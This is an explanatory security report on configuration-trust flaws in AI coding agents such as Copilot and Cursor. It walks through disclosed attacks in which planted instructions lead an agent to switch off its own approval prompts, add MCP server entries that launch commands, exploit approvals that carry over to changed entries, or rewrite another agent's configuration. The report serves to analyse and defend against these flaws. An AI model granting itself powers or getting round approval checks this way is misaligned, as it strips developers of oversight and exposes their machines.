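# Configuration-trust flaws in AI coding agents inside local code editors

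## How a coding agent in an editor works, and which files govern it

A coding agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read and edit files and run commands in a programming project. Many developers use one inside a code editor on their own computer. GitHub Copilot works in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's free editor, and Cursor is a separate editor built on VS Code's open-source code. In *Takedown*, a security study of eight coding agents, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) distinguish them from earlier AI coding tools, which could complete a line of code or draft a comment but could not carry out a task of several steps. Text files, some of which are copied along with the project, determine which programs the editor starts for the agent and which of the agent's actions need the developer's permission. The flaws that security researchers reported in 2025 lie in how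 editors handled these files.

### The model and the client

A language model takes in text and returns text. It cannot open a file or start a program itself. The client, a local program such as an editor, an editor extension or a command-line tool, reads the model's reply and carries out any action requested in it. Kasper (2026) describes this division in Microsoft's editor in *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code*. Microsoft calls the client a "harness".

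The model and the agent usually run in different places. According to VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, a provider can host the model even when the agent edits files locally. When it does, each request sends messages, pieces of code and earlier results over the network. Some developers run a model on their own machine, but the division of labour stays the same.

A client can offer several models, and the same model can be available in several clients. As of late 2026, VS Code users can choose among clients including Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. According to VS Code's *Understand agent harnesses*, the choice of client affects which approval modes are available. Switching models within one client therefore doesn't change the available modes.

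An agent's actions take effect where its tools run, which in a local session is the developer's own machine, as VS Code's *Use tools with agents* explains. An unrestricted command there has the same access as the developer's account, so it can read private keys in the home folder, delete files or push code to an employer's repository. A sandbox limits this access by having the operating system restrict which files and network addresses a process can reach. Under the defaults in Cursor's *Run modes*, a sandboxed terminal command can write inside the project and in temporary folders but cannot reach the network, and Cursor asks the user before running a command outside the sandbox. VS Code has a comparable sandbox, still in preview on macOS and Linux and experimental on Windows. It covers terminal commands and the processes they start, but not the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing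 files, which go through permission checks instead.

### One request through the loop

Suppose a developer opens a small JavaScript project and asks the agent to find and fix the cause of its failing tests. The client puts this message into a longer text, the prompt. According to Kasper, the prompt also contains standing instructions to the model, an outline of the project, the conversation so far and any custom instructions. The client sends the model this prompt and a list of tools. Each tool is a single capability, such as reading a file, replacing text in a file or running a terminal command, and has a description and a fixed format for its inputs.

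The model's first reply is a tool call, a request for the client to read the failing test and the code it checks. The client reads the files, adds their contents to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. The developer probably won't see a confirmation prompt at this stage. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that VS Code runs some standard tools, including file reading, automatically because a prompt at every call would be tedious.

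Next the model asks to run the tests. Kasper prints a request of just this sort:

`{"name": "run_in_terminal", "arguments": {"command": "npm test"}}`

The tool call is still only text. The client checks that the arguments fit the tool's format and then applies its permission rules. Unless a rule or an earlier approval already covers the command, the client shows an approval prompt, a dialog asking the developer to allow the action. The developer can choose "Allow Once", "Skip" or a broader option that covers the same command for the rest of the session. Suppose the developer chooses the broader option. The client then starts the process, captures its output and returns it to the model.

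The output points to a wrong comparison in one function, and the model replies with an edit, which the client writes into the file. According to VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes*, an edit awaiting review is already on disk. "Keep" clears the pending mark, and "Undo" restores the old text. Any program that reads the file before the developer reviews the edit gets the new version. Cursor also saves changes immediately, and its documentation warns that with automatic reloading on, changed code may run before the developer has looked at it. VS Code's list of pending edits is incomplete because it tracks edits made by supported editing tools but misses changes made by terminal commands or scripts.

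The model calls the test command again. The session approval covers the command, so no approval prompt appears. The tests pass, the client returns the result, and the model's next reply contains no tool call, which ends the loop. One message from the developer has led to five calls to the model, and the client has rebuilt the model's prompt for each.

### Settings, and why projects carry them

VS Code stores many of the client's permission rules in the same files as ordinary preferences such as font size. VS Code's *User and workspace settings* distinguishes two main levels of settings. User settings are stored in `settings.json` in a person's profile and apply to every project they open. Workspace settings apply only while a particular project is open (a workspace is the project folder, or set of folders, open in the editor). They are normally stored in a second `settings.json`, inside a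 folder named `.vscode` at the top of the project.

When user and workspace settings conflict, the workspace value generally applies, though an administrator's policy overrides both. If a setting consists of several named entries, VS Code merges the entries from both files and uses the workspace value only for those that conflict.

Projects include such files for convenience. A team may want everyone to use the same formatting rules, or to hide the folder of downloaded libraries from the file list. If one member stores those settings in the `.vscode` folder, everyone who copies the repository with Git, the version-control program most teams use to record and share code, gets them too. Anyone who opens a stranger's repository gets the stranger's settings the same way.

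Microsoft limits what the project's settings file can do. The file cannot override application-wide settings about updates and security, and four settings that name a program, including the path to Git, work only at user level. VS Code warns the user the first time a workspace defines one of the four and ignores the value from then on. In local Copilot sessions, permissions for terminal commands and web addresses also follow the user's settings rather than the workspace's, according to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*.

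A governing file is a configuration file whose contents determine which programs the client starts or which actions need approval. The client applies it regardless of what the model returns. A file of custom instructions (such as "write tests for every new function") is not a governing file, even when it is in the same folder. Its text goes into the prompt and influences the model's replies, but the model may not follow it.

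### Starting an MCP server means starting a program

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a helper program that gives the agent tools through this protocol, for instance to query a database or operate a web browser. Some servers run elsewhere on the network, and the configuration then holds a web address. A local one needs a command. VS Code's *MCP configuration reference* gives this harmless entry for Playwright, a tool that controls a web browser:

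```json
{
  "servers": {
    "playwright": {
      "type": "stdio",
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@playwright/mcp@latest"]
    }
  }
}
```

`playwright` is the server's name, which the project's authors choose freely. The type, `stdio`, means the client and server exchange messages through the program's standard input and output. The `command` field names the program the client starts, and `args` lists the arguments the client passes to it. Here the program is `npx`, which fetches a published JavaScript package and runs it. The `-y` argument approves installation without a prompt. `@latest` selects the newest version, so the code that runs can change while the entry stays the same.

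The `command` field accepts any program that the system can find by name or full path. Whether the program is an MCP server becomes clear only once it is running. Starting a server therefore runs the command line in the file, with the developer's rights, before the agent has used any of the server's tools. On macOS and Linux, a setting in the entry can enable a sandbox around the server, but that setting is in the same file as the command.

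VS Code and Cursor both read such entries at user level and at project level. Cursor's documentation places the user's copy in the home folder, for tools that should be available everywhere. The main governing files in the two editors are these:

| File | Where it applies | What its contents decide |
|---|---|---|
| `settings.json` in the VS Code user profile | Every project | Which commands, edits and web addresses need no approval prompt |
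| `.vscode/settings.json` | One project | Project values, which can include paths to programs such as code checkers |
| Task definitions in `.vscode` | One project | Scripts and programs that VS Code can run as tasks |
| `.vscode/mcp.json` or `.mcp.json` | One project | Commands that start MCP servers |
| `~/.copilot/mcp-config.json` | Every project, in Copilot | Commands that start MCP servers |
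| `.cursor/mcp.json` | One project, in Cursor | Commands that start MCP servers |
| `~/.cursor/mcp.json` | Every project, in Cursor | Commands that start MCP servers |

Cursor also has a `sandbox.json`, which sets what a sandboxed command can reach. According to Cursor's *Run modes*, the project's copy takes priority over the user's, but neither can weaken a team administrator's policy or Cursor's built-in rules.

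### Auto-approval and workspace trust

Auto-approval is a setting that lets the agent take some or nearly all actions without asking for permission. An agent that asked at every step would be of little use, and people stop reading a prompt they see repeatedly. In VS Code's Copilot sessions, the default level, "Manual permissions", asks about any action that no rule or saved approval covers. "Assisted permissions" has a second language model review each tool call and asks the user only about those the model does not approve. "Allow all" runs every call without asking, and a separate global setting does the same across all workspaces.

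Rules for particular actions sit below these levels. VS Code's default rules let common read-only terminal commands run without approval but require it for commands that delete files. A user who chooses "Always Allow" can save permission for an exact command or for every command that begins the same way, and the permission survives a restart. File-name patterns determine which edits need a prompt before the client saves them. Cursor's agent can change workspace files without approval, except for configuration files.

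Microsoft calls terminal auto-approval "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", because the software that splits a command line into its parts can miss some of them. Cursor also warns that people can get around its list of allowed commands.

Workspace trust is a separate editor-level control that lets the user decide whether a folder may run code and apply its own settings. Microsoft introduced it in 2021. VS Code's *Workspace Trust* (2021) explains that the decision is left to a person because the editor cannot tell whether code is malicious or where it came from, while the developer usually has some idea who wrote it. Until the developer grants trust, the folder stays in Restricted Mode. According to the current edition of *Workspace Trust*, this mode disables or limits AI agents, the terminal, tasks, debugging, some workspace settings and many extensions. New folders now open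 in Restricted Mode by default, with a banner from which the user can grant trust.

When a user trusts a folder in VS Code, that trust extends to its subfolders. According to VS Code's security guide, MCP servers in the project's configuration can then start without a separate trust prompt. Cursor supports workspace trust but leaves it off by default. Its documentation describes a separate check for MCP, in which the user must approve each connection and each call to a tool they haven't allowed in advance.

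### Prompt injection, code execution and the naming of flaws

Prompt injection is text that a model reads and obeys as if it were an instruction from the user. Lee and colleagues distinguish two forms. In direct prompt injection, the attacker adds instructions to the user's input or to the standing instructions that precede it. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in outside content, such as a web page or a document, which the model reads while working on a legitimate request. For example, an agent that summarises a bug report reads whatever the person who filed it wrote.

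The loop makes this hard to prevent. VS Code labels standing instructions, user messages and tool output separately when it sends them, but, as GitHub explains, the service that receives them combines them into a single text before the model processes it. The prompt suggests that the user's words are instructions and that tool output is data, but the model may not follow that distinction. Even then, an injected instruction changes only the model's reply, and a client must act on that reply before a file changes or a program runs.

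As a security problem, code execution means that an attacker's program runs on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions. The agent in the example above also ran a program, but the developer had asked for and approved it.

A CVE number is the public identifier that a disclosed flaw receives under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme. It consists of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number. A CVSS score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The score depends on judgements such as how much the victim has to do, so a vendor and a public database can score the same flaw differently.

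## What counts as a configuration-trust flaw

A client has a configuration-trust flaw when it applies a governing file without first confirming that the user authorised the file's current contents. The missing check is the flaw, even if every file the client has read so far was harmless. A user authorises contents by writing them, or by agreeing to them with a fair idea of what they will do. Users don't authorise everything an agent later writes just by starting it, or every setting in a repository just by downloading it.

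*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its design for limiting what coding agents may do. The design trusts the developer's request and private settings, but not the project's configuration files, because any contributor to the repository can change them. The definition here differs in that a user can authorise a file from an untrusted source, provided the client asks properly.

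This definition also places the fault in the client. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), which analyzes a format for packaging instructions and scripts for agents, notes that the format's specification leaves each client to decide how to trust configuration. One vendor can therefore require confirmation without breaking compatibility or waiting for the others.

### Three kinds

The flaws fall into three kinds, which differ in who wrote the contents, what the user approved and when the contents take effect.

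| Kind | Who wrote the contents | What the user approved | When the contents take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-granted powers | The agent | Nothing, or only the task in general | Once the client reads the changed file, often in the same session |
| Carried-over approval | Anyone who could change the file after the approval | An earlier version | At a later start or reload, with no new prompt |
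| Effect before consent | Whoever supplied the repository | Nothing yet, or a dialog that did not disclose the effect | When the user opens the project or answers the dialog |

An agent has **self-granted powers** when it can, without the user's approval, write a file that expands its own permissions. In 2025 Copilot could add a line to a project's settings that switched off its own approval prompts, according to *GitHub Copilot* on the security blog Embrace The Red. The agent could also use that file to turn the editor's colour scheme red, which gave it no new power. The danger came from storing permissions with appearance settings in a file the agent could edit freely.

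A user's review counts as approval only if it happens before the change takes effect. SecurityWeek reports that in the Cursor flaw known as CurXecute, suggested edits to the MCP configuration were written to disk and ran before the user had accepted or rejected them. The edited file can also belong to another agent. Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* describes one agent rewriting the configuration of a second agent on the same machine. The second agent can then free the first from its restrictions.

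A client has a **carried-over approval** flaw when it attaches an approval to something that stays the same while the contents change. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) reported in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor attached approval to the name of an MCP entry, so a new command under an approved name ran without a prompt. They called this flaw MCPoison. According to MITRE's public record, *CVE-2025-54136*, an attacker needed either write access to a branch the victim was using or a way to write files on the victim's machine. A hostile colleague, or an outsider with a colleague's password, could meet the first condition.

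A related and long-known problem in computer security is "time-of-check to time-of-use", in which a program checks something, the thing changes, and the program proceeds as if it hadn't. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a literature survey, describes the version found in agents as acting on an outdated copy of something that has since changed. In Cursor, the client instead read the current command but relied on an old approval. Because the approval did not expire, the attacker didn't have to make the change within milliseconds.

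Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, finds that many attacks on coding agents share a pattern in which a check approves a name and a later step resolves that name to an object that nobody checked. Commey proposes binding the approval to the object.

In an **effect-before-consent** flaw, the governing file arrives with the repository, and the client applies it before the user has knowingly agreed. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes a clear case in Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent. A command from the repository ran while the dialog asking whether to trust the folder was still unanswered.

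The word "knowingly" makes other cases harder to classify. In an earlier test, Donenfeld and Vanunu did accept the dialog, whose wording suggested that Claude Code would run files only with the user's permission. The repository contained a hook, a command that the client runs automatically at a set point such as the start of a session. The hook ran immediately with no further prompt, though by accepting the dialog the user had hardly agreed to run it.

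Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes four command-line agents that start a project's MCP servers as soon as the developer accepts the folder. In most cases the dialog defaults to "yes", according to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*. Whether pressing Enter counts as knowing agreement depends on what the dialog disclosed, so the boundary of this kind of flaw is unclear.

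One attack can involve more than one kind of flaw. An agent under an attacker's influence might change the command in an MCP entry that the user has already approved. This attack works only if the client lets the agent write the file and then honours the old approval for the new command, so fixing either flaw would stop it.

### Official labels

The public databases have no category for configuration-trust flaws. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) classifies the Copilot flaw as command injection, and *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, classifies the Cursor flaw as operating-system command injection. Command injection normally means that a program builds a command from outside input without neutralising special characters.

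That describes the outcome better than the mistake, which was that Cursor didn't ask for approval again when the entry changed. The field in Cursor's file was meant to hold a command, so cleaning its contents could not make an unauthorised command acceptable. Charikov and colleagues found that after the July 2025 update, even adding a space to the entry triggered a new prompt.

MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques has a closer entry, *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, but it describes what an attacker does rather than what the client fails to check. The entry also covers changes to an agent's standing instructions and knowledge sources, which affect only what the model reads. It does not obviously fit a repository whose configuration was malicious from the start.

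### Whether all of this is only prompt injection

Several of the best-known attacks began with prompt injection, so the whole class can look like a branch of that problem. Embrace The Red planted instructions in a source file for Copilot to read. The Hacker News also lists prompt injection as the first step in IDEsaster, a collection of more than 30 flaws in AI editors. Those attacks would fail if models never obeyed planted text.

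A model that resisted every prompt injection would not stop approval from carrying over to a changed command, or configuration from taking effect before the user consents. An attacker could change the command under an approved MCP entry's name, and Cursor itself read the file and ran the new command when the project opened. The Hacker News also reports a flaw in OpenAI's command-line agent, Codex CLI, which ran the commands in MCP entries at start-up without asking. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes code running in trusted Codex and Claude Code projects before the developer had typed anything and without any response from a model.

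Self-granted powers do depend on the model, because something has to make the agent write the file. An outside attacker normally uses prompt injection to do this, but the injection only delivers the request. Bouras and colleagues call the underlying arrangement a "confused deputy", a program that holds the user's privileges while someone else chooses what it does with them.

The CapScope system fixes an agent's permissions before the agent reads any file in the repository and refuses tool calls outside them. It does not try to stop the model from following planted instructions. In a test on five Python repair tasks, the injected action succeeded in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under the three comparison set-ups. A client can therefore block most injected actions even when the model follows the planted instructions.

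*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) makes a similar argument about a different incident, in which hidden instructions in a GitHub issue led a coding agent to leak credentials. It says indirect prompt injection is a correct but incomplete diagnosis, because the agent also had access to too many files and someone had installed its MCP server without checking where it came from.

Prompt injection can also do harm without touching a governing file. In an example from Bouras and colleagues, an attacker plants a message in test output instructing the agent to replace a signing key in an ordinary source file. If the agent complies, the attacker can forge login tokens for the finished application, even though no settings on the developer's machine have changed.

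### Defective tools, rule files and compromised packages

A defective tool is a program that the user authorised but that contains a bug. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) cites mcp-remote, a widely used library for connecting to MCP servers. A bug in the library let a malicious server run commands on the machine that connected to it. Users were exposed even if they had written the configuration entry themselves and never changed it. The bug had to be fixed in the library, and a stricter approval prompt for the entry would not have removed it.

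Rule files, the custom instructions described earlier, are not governing files because they are added to the prompt. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) draws the same distinction. Rule files are still dangerous, because a hostile one can deliver the injection that leads an agent to grant itself powers. All eight agents that Lee and colleagues studied kept rule files inside the workspace, and seven added them to the prompt without notifying the user.

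Whether a file is a governing file depends on its function, not its name or format. Datadog Security Labs found that some skill files, which look like instructions for the model, could run commands before the model received the text, so those files are governing files.

A compromised package or editor extension is malicious code that the developer has already installed, so it can do harm without a configuration flaw, though it may use one to persist. Datadog Security Labs mentions three malicious packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, that installed Claude Code hooks that ran whenever a developer reopened an affected project. The packages caused the original break-in, and the hooks let the attacker return.

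### Four test cases

If an agent changes a build script and the developer later runs the build by hand, this is not a configuration-trust flaw, because the developer starts the program and the client plays no part. Commey reaches the same practical conclusion about an edited Makefile (a common form of build script), arguing that only a review of the change can settle whether it is safe, not a rule in the agent's software.

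*Cuckoo Attack* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) groups build scripts with editor configuration because an attacker can hide a command in either, and developers seldom reread such files once they work. This grouping suits the study of how an attack persists, but it is less useful for deciding what a client should check. If the editor runs a build script automatically when the folder opens, the file that triggers the run is a governing file, and authorisation is again at issue.

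A settings change also falls outside the class if the client shows exactly what the agent proposes to change and the user accepts before it takes effect. This is true even if the change is harmful and the user was careless, because the user authorised its contents.

The verdict depends on whether the preview is accurate. In Cursor versions up to 1.7.28, a specially made installation link could hide the command that the user was accepting, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-64106* (2025). Commey cites another case in which six coding assistants followed a link inside the project and wrote to a file in the user's home folder, while the dialog showed only the link's name. If a governing file takes effect in such a case, the flaw belongs to the class, because the client applied contents other than those the user agreed to.

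An approved remote server that later changes its behaviour is a borderline case. Security researchers call this a "rug pull". In an example from *ETDI* (2025), a user allows a tool to use the internet and change the desktop wallpaper, and the provider alters the tool's code weeks later. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that clients do not alert the user when a tool's definition changes.

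This case falls outside the class because it is a failure of trust in a supplier. It resembles carried-over approval in that an old agreement covers something new, but the governing file holds only the server's address, which the user approved and which hasn't changed. A client that compared every character of the file with the approved version would find no difference. To detect the change, the client would have to separately check the tool definitions that the server sends, and even that would miss new code behind an unchanged definition.

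The hardest case is a configuration entry that is unchanged but points to a script that has changed. Since version 0.129.0, for example, Codex has stored a hash (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does) of each hook definition that isn't centrally managed, and it skips a new or altered hook until the user reviews it. Datadog Security Labs points out that the hash covers the definition but not the script it names. Someone with write access to the repository can therefore edit the script without changing the hash.

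This case falls outside the definition as worded, because the user did authorise the governing file's current contents. It is still the same mistake under Commey's principle, but one step later, because an approved name leads to an unapproved object. There is a good argument for extending the definition to scripts inside the project, which a client could hash in the same way. But it is hard to decide where to stop, since the script may load other files, and those may load packages from the internet.

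The Playwright entry shown earlier has this property by design because it uses `@latest`. Such entries are common. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,660 agent set-ups in public GitHub repositories. They found MCP packages without a fixed version in 9.8% of all the set-ups and in 24.5% of those that configured MCP. This report uses the narrower definition and treats a changed script behind an unchanged entry as a separate gap, which can remain after a vendor has fixed carried-over approval.

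## Agents that could rewrite the files that govern them

In the summer of 2025, security researchers showed that the agents in GitHub Copilot and Cursor could grant themselves powers by writing to a text file. In Copilot, the file switched off approval prompts, so the client would run any command the agent requested. In Cursor, the file named a program, which the client started without further action from the model. Both vendors released fixes within weeks, but public accounts of them differ on basic points, including which versions are safe.

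### How Copilot could switch off its own prompts

Johann Rehberger, the security researcher behind the blog Embrace The Red, noticed that Copilot's agent mode could create and change files in the workspace without approval, and that its edits went straight to disk instead of waiting in memory as a proposal. He then looked for VS Code features that depend on settings inside the project folder and soon found the auto-approval setting, called `chat.tools.autoApprove` at the time. When on, it let Copilot run terminal commands and browse the web without asking. Microsoft classed the setting as experimental, but it was included in the ordinary release of VS Code and worked on Windows, macOS and Linux.

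Each of these design choices is defensible on its own, since developers can usually undo a bad edit with Git and some people want to let an agent run unattended. Together, they let anyone who could get the agent to make one edit also decide whether the developer saw any later approval prompts.

The attack begins with an indirect prompt injection in a source file, web page, GitHub issue or tool output that the developer asks the agent for help with. If the model follows the injected text, it requests an edit that adds the auto-approval setting to the project's `settings.json`, and the client creates the file and its folder if they don't exist. (One step in Rehberger's post puts the file in the home folder, but the rest of the post and GitHub's description of the attack put it in the project.) The setting takes effect immediately, so when the model then requests a terminal command, the client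 runs it without the developer's approval.

| | Before the write | After the write |
|---|---|---|
| Project's `settings.json` | Missing, or without the auto-approval line | Switches auto-approval on |
| User's own settings | Auto-approval off | Auto-approval off |
| Agent edits a workspace file | No approval prompt | No approval prompt |
| Agent requests a terminal command | Approval prompt | Command runs at once |

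Only the project file changed, not the model or its tools. The file's auto-approval setting took priority over the user's, so a developer who later checked their own user settings would have found auto-approval still off.

In the demonstration on Embrace The Red, a developer asks Copilot about a source file that contains the planted text, and the calculator opens. Researchers often open the calculator as a harmless way to show that they could have run any program. Rehberger also showed Copilot downloading malware that connected the machine to a server controlled by an attacker. He argued that the flaw made a virus possible, because code running on one machine could plant the same instructions in the developer's other projects and push them to shared repositories, where colleagues' agents would read them.

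When Microsoft asked whether he had anything to add, Rehberger found other files that the agent could use in the same way. The agent could write task definitions in the `.vscode` folder or add entries for fake MCP servers, and either could lead to code execution. A fix that dealt only with the auto-approval setting would not have prevented these attacks.

### Four separate discoveries

GitHub's own review had already found the same weakness in a different way. In late May 2025, Michael Stepankin, whom the technology news site The Stack names as the researcher behind GitHub's post on prompt injection, tested Copilot with instructions planted in a GitHub issue. When he asked Copilot about the issue, the agent edited his user-level `settings.json`, which is outside the project, and replaced the command that launched an MCP server he had already set up. VS Code reloaded the configuration immediately,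 and the calculator opened before he could review the change.

Stepankin traced the problem to the editing tool saving its changes immediately. The design was deliberate, because the agent works through several files step by step and later steps depend on earlier ones. He considered this attack easier to notice than two others he had found, which sent an access token to an outside website, because the editor displays the changed file. But the program has already started by the time the developer sees the change.

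Rehberger reported his version to Microsoft on 29 June 2025. Microsoft reproduced it, asked follow-up questions, and a few weeks later told him that it was already tracking the issue and would patch it by August. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security Industries and Ari Marzouk had also reported it. Microsoft's advisory credits all three, with Marzouk spelled "Marzuk", according to the copy held by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (*GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, 2025). Including Stepankin, four people found the weakness separately. It was probably not hard to find for anyone who had the editor running and looked at which files the agent could write to.

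Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2025-53773 on 12 August with a CVSS score of 7.8, according to MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025). The score reflects an attack that needs no prior access or unusual conditions and can seriously damage the secrecy, integrity and availability of the victim's data. It would have been higher if the attack had not required user action. Microsoft describes this action as triggering the payload "in the application", which in Rehberger's demonstration meant asking the agent about a file containing the payload. "Remote" in the advisory's title refers to the attacker's location, as the malicious action happens on the developer's machine.

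### What the fix changed

Rehberger wrote on Embrace The Red that Microsoft's monthly security release for August fixed the flaw. The advisory does not explain how. CIRCL's copy and MITRE's record both list the affected software as Visual Studio 2022, from version 17.14.0 up to but not including 17.14.12. Rehberger's demonstrations used VS Code, a separate and newer Microsoft product. A company that checked its installed software against the CVE record alone would flag Visual Studio and miss VS Code.

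Visual Studio Code's release notes, *July 2025 (version 1.103)* (2025), dated 7 August, describe a new dialog that asks the user to trust an MCP server the first time it starts after its configuration changes. The same release let users have servers start automatically, and Microsoft said it added the dialog because users might otherwise run unwanted commands without knowing it. The dialog is relevant to the method in Stepankin's test, where a changed entry started a program, but it would not have stopped the agent from turning off approval prompts.

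Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), published on 11 September, introduced a change that directly affects Rehberger's route. From this version on, the agent asks for confirmation before it edits certain files. By default these are files in common system folders, files outside the workspace, and dotfiles, which are files or folders whose names begin with a dot, such as `.vscode`. GitHub (2025) announced the same confirmation a day later as "an additional layer of safety". Users can change which file patterns need confirmation. VS Code stores those patterns as a setting, so the list is safe only while it covers the files that hold settings. Researchers later found files that govern agents but that lists of this kind had missed.

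Rehberger described the flaw as fixed in August, but the confirmation for sensitive files did not reach the standard release of VS Code until September. Before then, GitHub's post listed it as coming soon and available only in Insiders, the preview edition. The post also reported that the agent could no longer edit files outside the workspace. This protected the user-level file in Stepankin's test but not the file in Rehberger's attack, which was inside the workspace. Microsoft may have made a further change to VS Code in August that the advisory does not describe. The documented behaviour supports counting VS Code as protected only from version 1.104.

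In September, Microsoft also renamed the auto-approval setting `chat.tools.global.autoApprove`. Old values did not carry over, so everyone who had it on had to turn it on again. VS Code also began to show a warning before the setting first took effect and let users back out. Microsoft attributed the changes to user mistakes rather than attacks. It said people had been enabling the setting without thinking through the consequences, and some wrongly believed that automatic approval of terminal commands depended on it.

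These changes would still have made Rehberger's attack harder, because the line written to the file would have had no effect until someone answered a warning in the editor. The same release added a similar step for terminal commands. Users could still write rules for which commands need no approval, but the rules had no effect until the user opted in through a menu in the Chat view.

### What "global" means in the current setting

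The setting is called "global" because it applies in every workspace. It is off by default, and an organisation can control it centrally, according to Visual Studio Code's *AI settings reference*. For automatic approval in a single conversation, VS Code's current documentation recommends the session-level "Allow all" instead.

The setting's name does not indicate which files can turn it on. A setting that affects every workspace can still be changed by a value in one project's file, and such a value was the source of the danger in 2025. The documented protections are a confirmation before the agent edits a dotfile and a warning at first use. Someone who has already accepted the warning may therefore be protected only by the edit confirmation.

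Organisations can set a firmer control through an administrator's policy. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings reference* describes a policy that turns off global auto-approval in VS Code and prevents users from turning it back on. An agent then cannot enable it by writing a line into a project. The policy does little for a person working alone, who has no administrator and whose agent may run under the same account that holds the settings.

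### How a new entry in Cursor started a program

In Cursor, an attacker could get commands to run without the agent changing the approval settings. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes an attack that the research group Aim Labs named CurXecute. The developer has connected Cursor to the workplace chat service Slack through an ordinary MCP server, and the attacker posts a message in a public Slack channel. When the agent fetches the message, the text leads it to "improve" the user-level file `~/.cursor/mcp.json` by adding a server. The command in the new entry only creates an empty file in this example, but it could be any command the developer's account can run.

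Abu identifies two faults that together made this work. Cursor started any new server entry in the file immediately, without confirmation. It also saved the agent's suggested edits to disk before the user had decided on them, so rejecting them came too late. Fixing either fault would have blocked this example, because Cursor would have had no entry to start or would have waited for the user's answer before starting it.

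The Slack server worked as designed in this attack by delivering a message. Abu notes that any server that brings in outside material can be used the same way, including one connected to an issue tracker, a customer support inbox or a search engine. The attacker needs only a place to write something that the agent will later read, not access to the repository or the developer's machine.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Cursor on 7 July 2025. Cursor merged a patch into its main code the next day and scheduled it for version 1.3. By comparison, Microsoft published its advisory about six weeks after Rehberger's report.

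### The gap between editing a file and creating one

The official record of the same flaw, CVE-2025-54135, describes a different mistake. According to MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), Cursor's agent could write ordinary files in the workspace without approval. It needed approval to edit an existing dotfile, but not to create a new one. The record includes `.cursor/mcp.json`, the project-level list of MCP servers, among the dotfiles because its folder's name begins with a dot.

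| File in the workspace | Already present | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file | No approval prompt | No approval prompt |
| Dotfile, such as `.cursor/mcp.json` | Approval prompt | No approval prompt |

The exposed projects were therefore those with no MCP configuration of their own. A developer who had never set up a project-level server was easier to attack than one who had. Opening a repository that contained only source code left the developer unprotected.

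A rule that restricts an agent from overwriting files but not from creating them makes sense if its purpose is to protect the user's work, because creating a file destroys nothing. It makes much less sense for files that govern the agent, where the danger is what the new contents will do. The user has not authorised those contents, whether the agent created the file or altered it. Copilot did not make this distinction, but such a rule would have left a gap there too, because Rehberger's attack created the settings file when the project lacked one.

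### Where the two accounts of CurXecute differ

Abu describes an attack on the file in the user's home folder, which applies to every project, while the CVE record covers the file in the workspace. In Abu's account, approval comes too late because Cursor has already saved the edit and started the server. In the record, creating a new file requires no approval at all. Abu's attack also works on a file that already exists, whereas the one described in the record works only if the file does not exist yet.

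SecurityWeek's *Several Vulnerabilities Patched in AI Code Editor Cursor* reports both versions in successive paragraphs and quotes Cursor's advisory, which refers to sensitive MCP files "on the host", a phrase that fits either location. Both accounts may be accurate, since Cursor and the discoverers may be describing different routes to the same outcome. Asking the user before starting any new MCP server would have closed both routes.

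The accounts also differ on which version fixed the flaw. Abu and SecurityWeek give 1.3, and Abu describes all earlier releases as vulnerable, while the CVE record lists everything below 1.3.9 as affected. The patch for the user-level file might have arrived before the one for new workspace files, but none of the three sources explains the difference. Version 1.3.9 is the safer one to use because it covers both accounts.

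Abu found that Cursor started new entries without confirmation, whereas Charikov and colleagues found in the MCPoison case that Cursor asked the user to approve a new entry. Cursor may have treated the user-level and project-level files differently, or the two teams may have tested different versions. The discrepancy affects how much a developer would have seen on screen, but in both cases Cursor ran a command that the developer had not approved.

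### The same gap in Cursor's editor settings

Cursor also reads settings from the `.vscode` folder. If a project had no `.vscode/settings.json`, an agent under an attacker's influence could also create that file without approval and use it to run code. GCVE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable prompt injection via Editor Special Files* (2025) covers this flaw, CVE-2025-54130, which Cursor also fixed in version 1.3.9. GitHub assigned both CVE numbers, reserving them on 16 July and publishing them on 5 August.

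A fix confined to MCP would have been too narrow to cover the companion flaw. Asking before a new server starts does not stop the editor from running other programs named in a settings file. In both flaws, the agent could create a configuration file unnoticed, and the same problem applies to every such file the editor reads.

CurXecute also has a better official label than the flaws discussed earlier. *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* (2025), from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists it as operating-system command injection and also places it in a category for programs that take in functionality from a source they do not control. GitHub classified the companion flaw as "improper authorization", which comes close to naming the missing check, while NVD classified it as "other". The two flaws have nearly identical descriptions and the same fixed version, but their official classifications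 differ, so a search of the databases by category would probably find one without the other.

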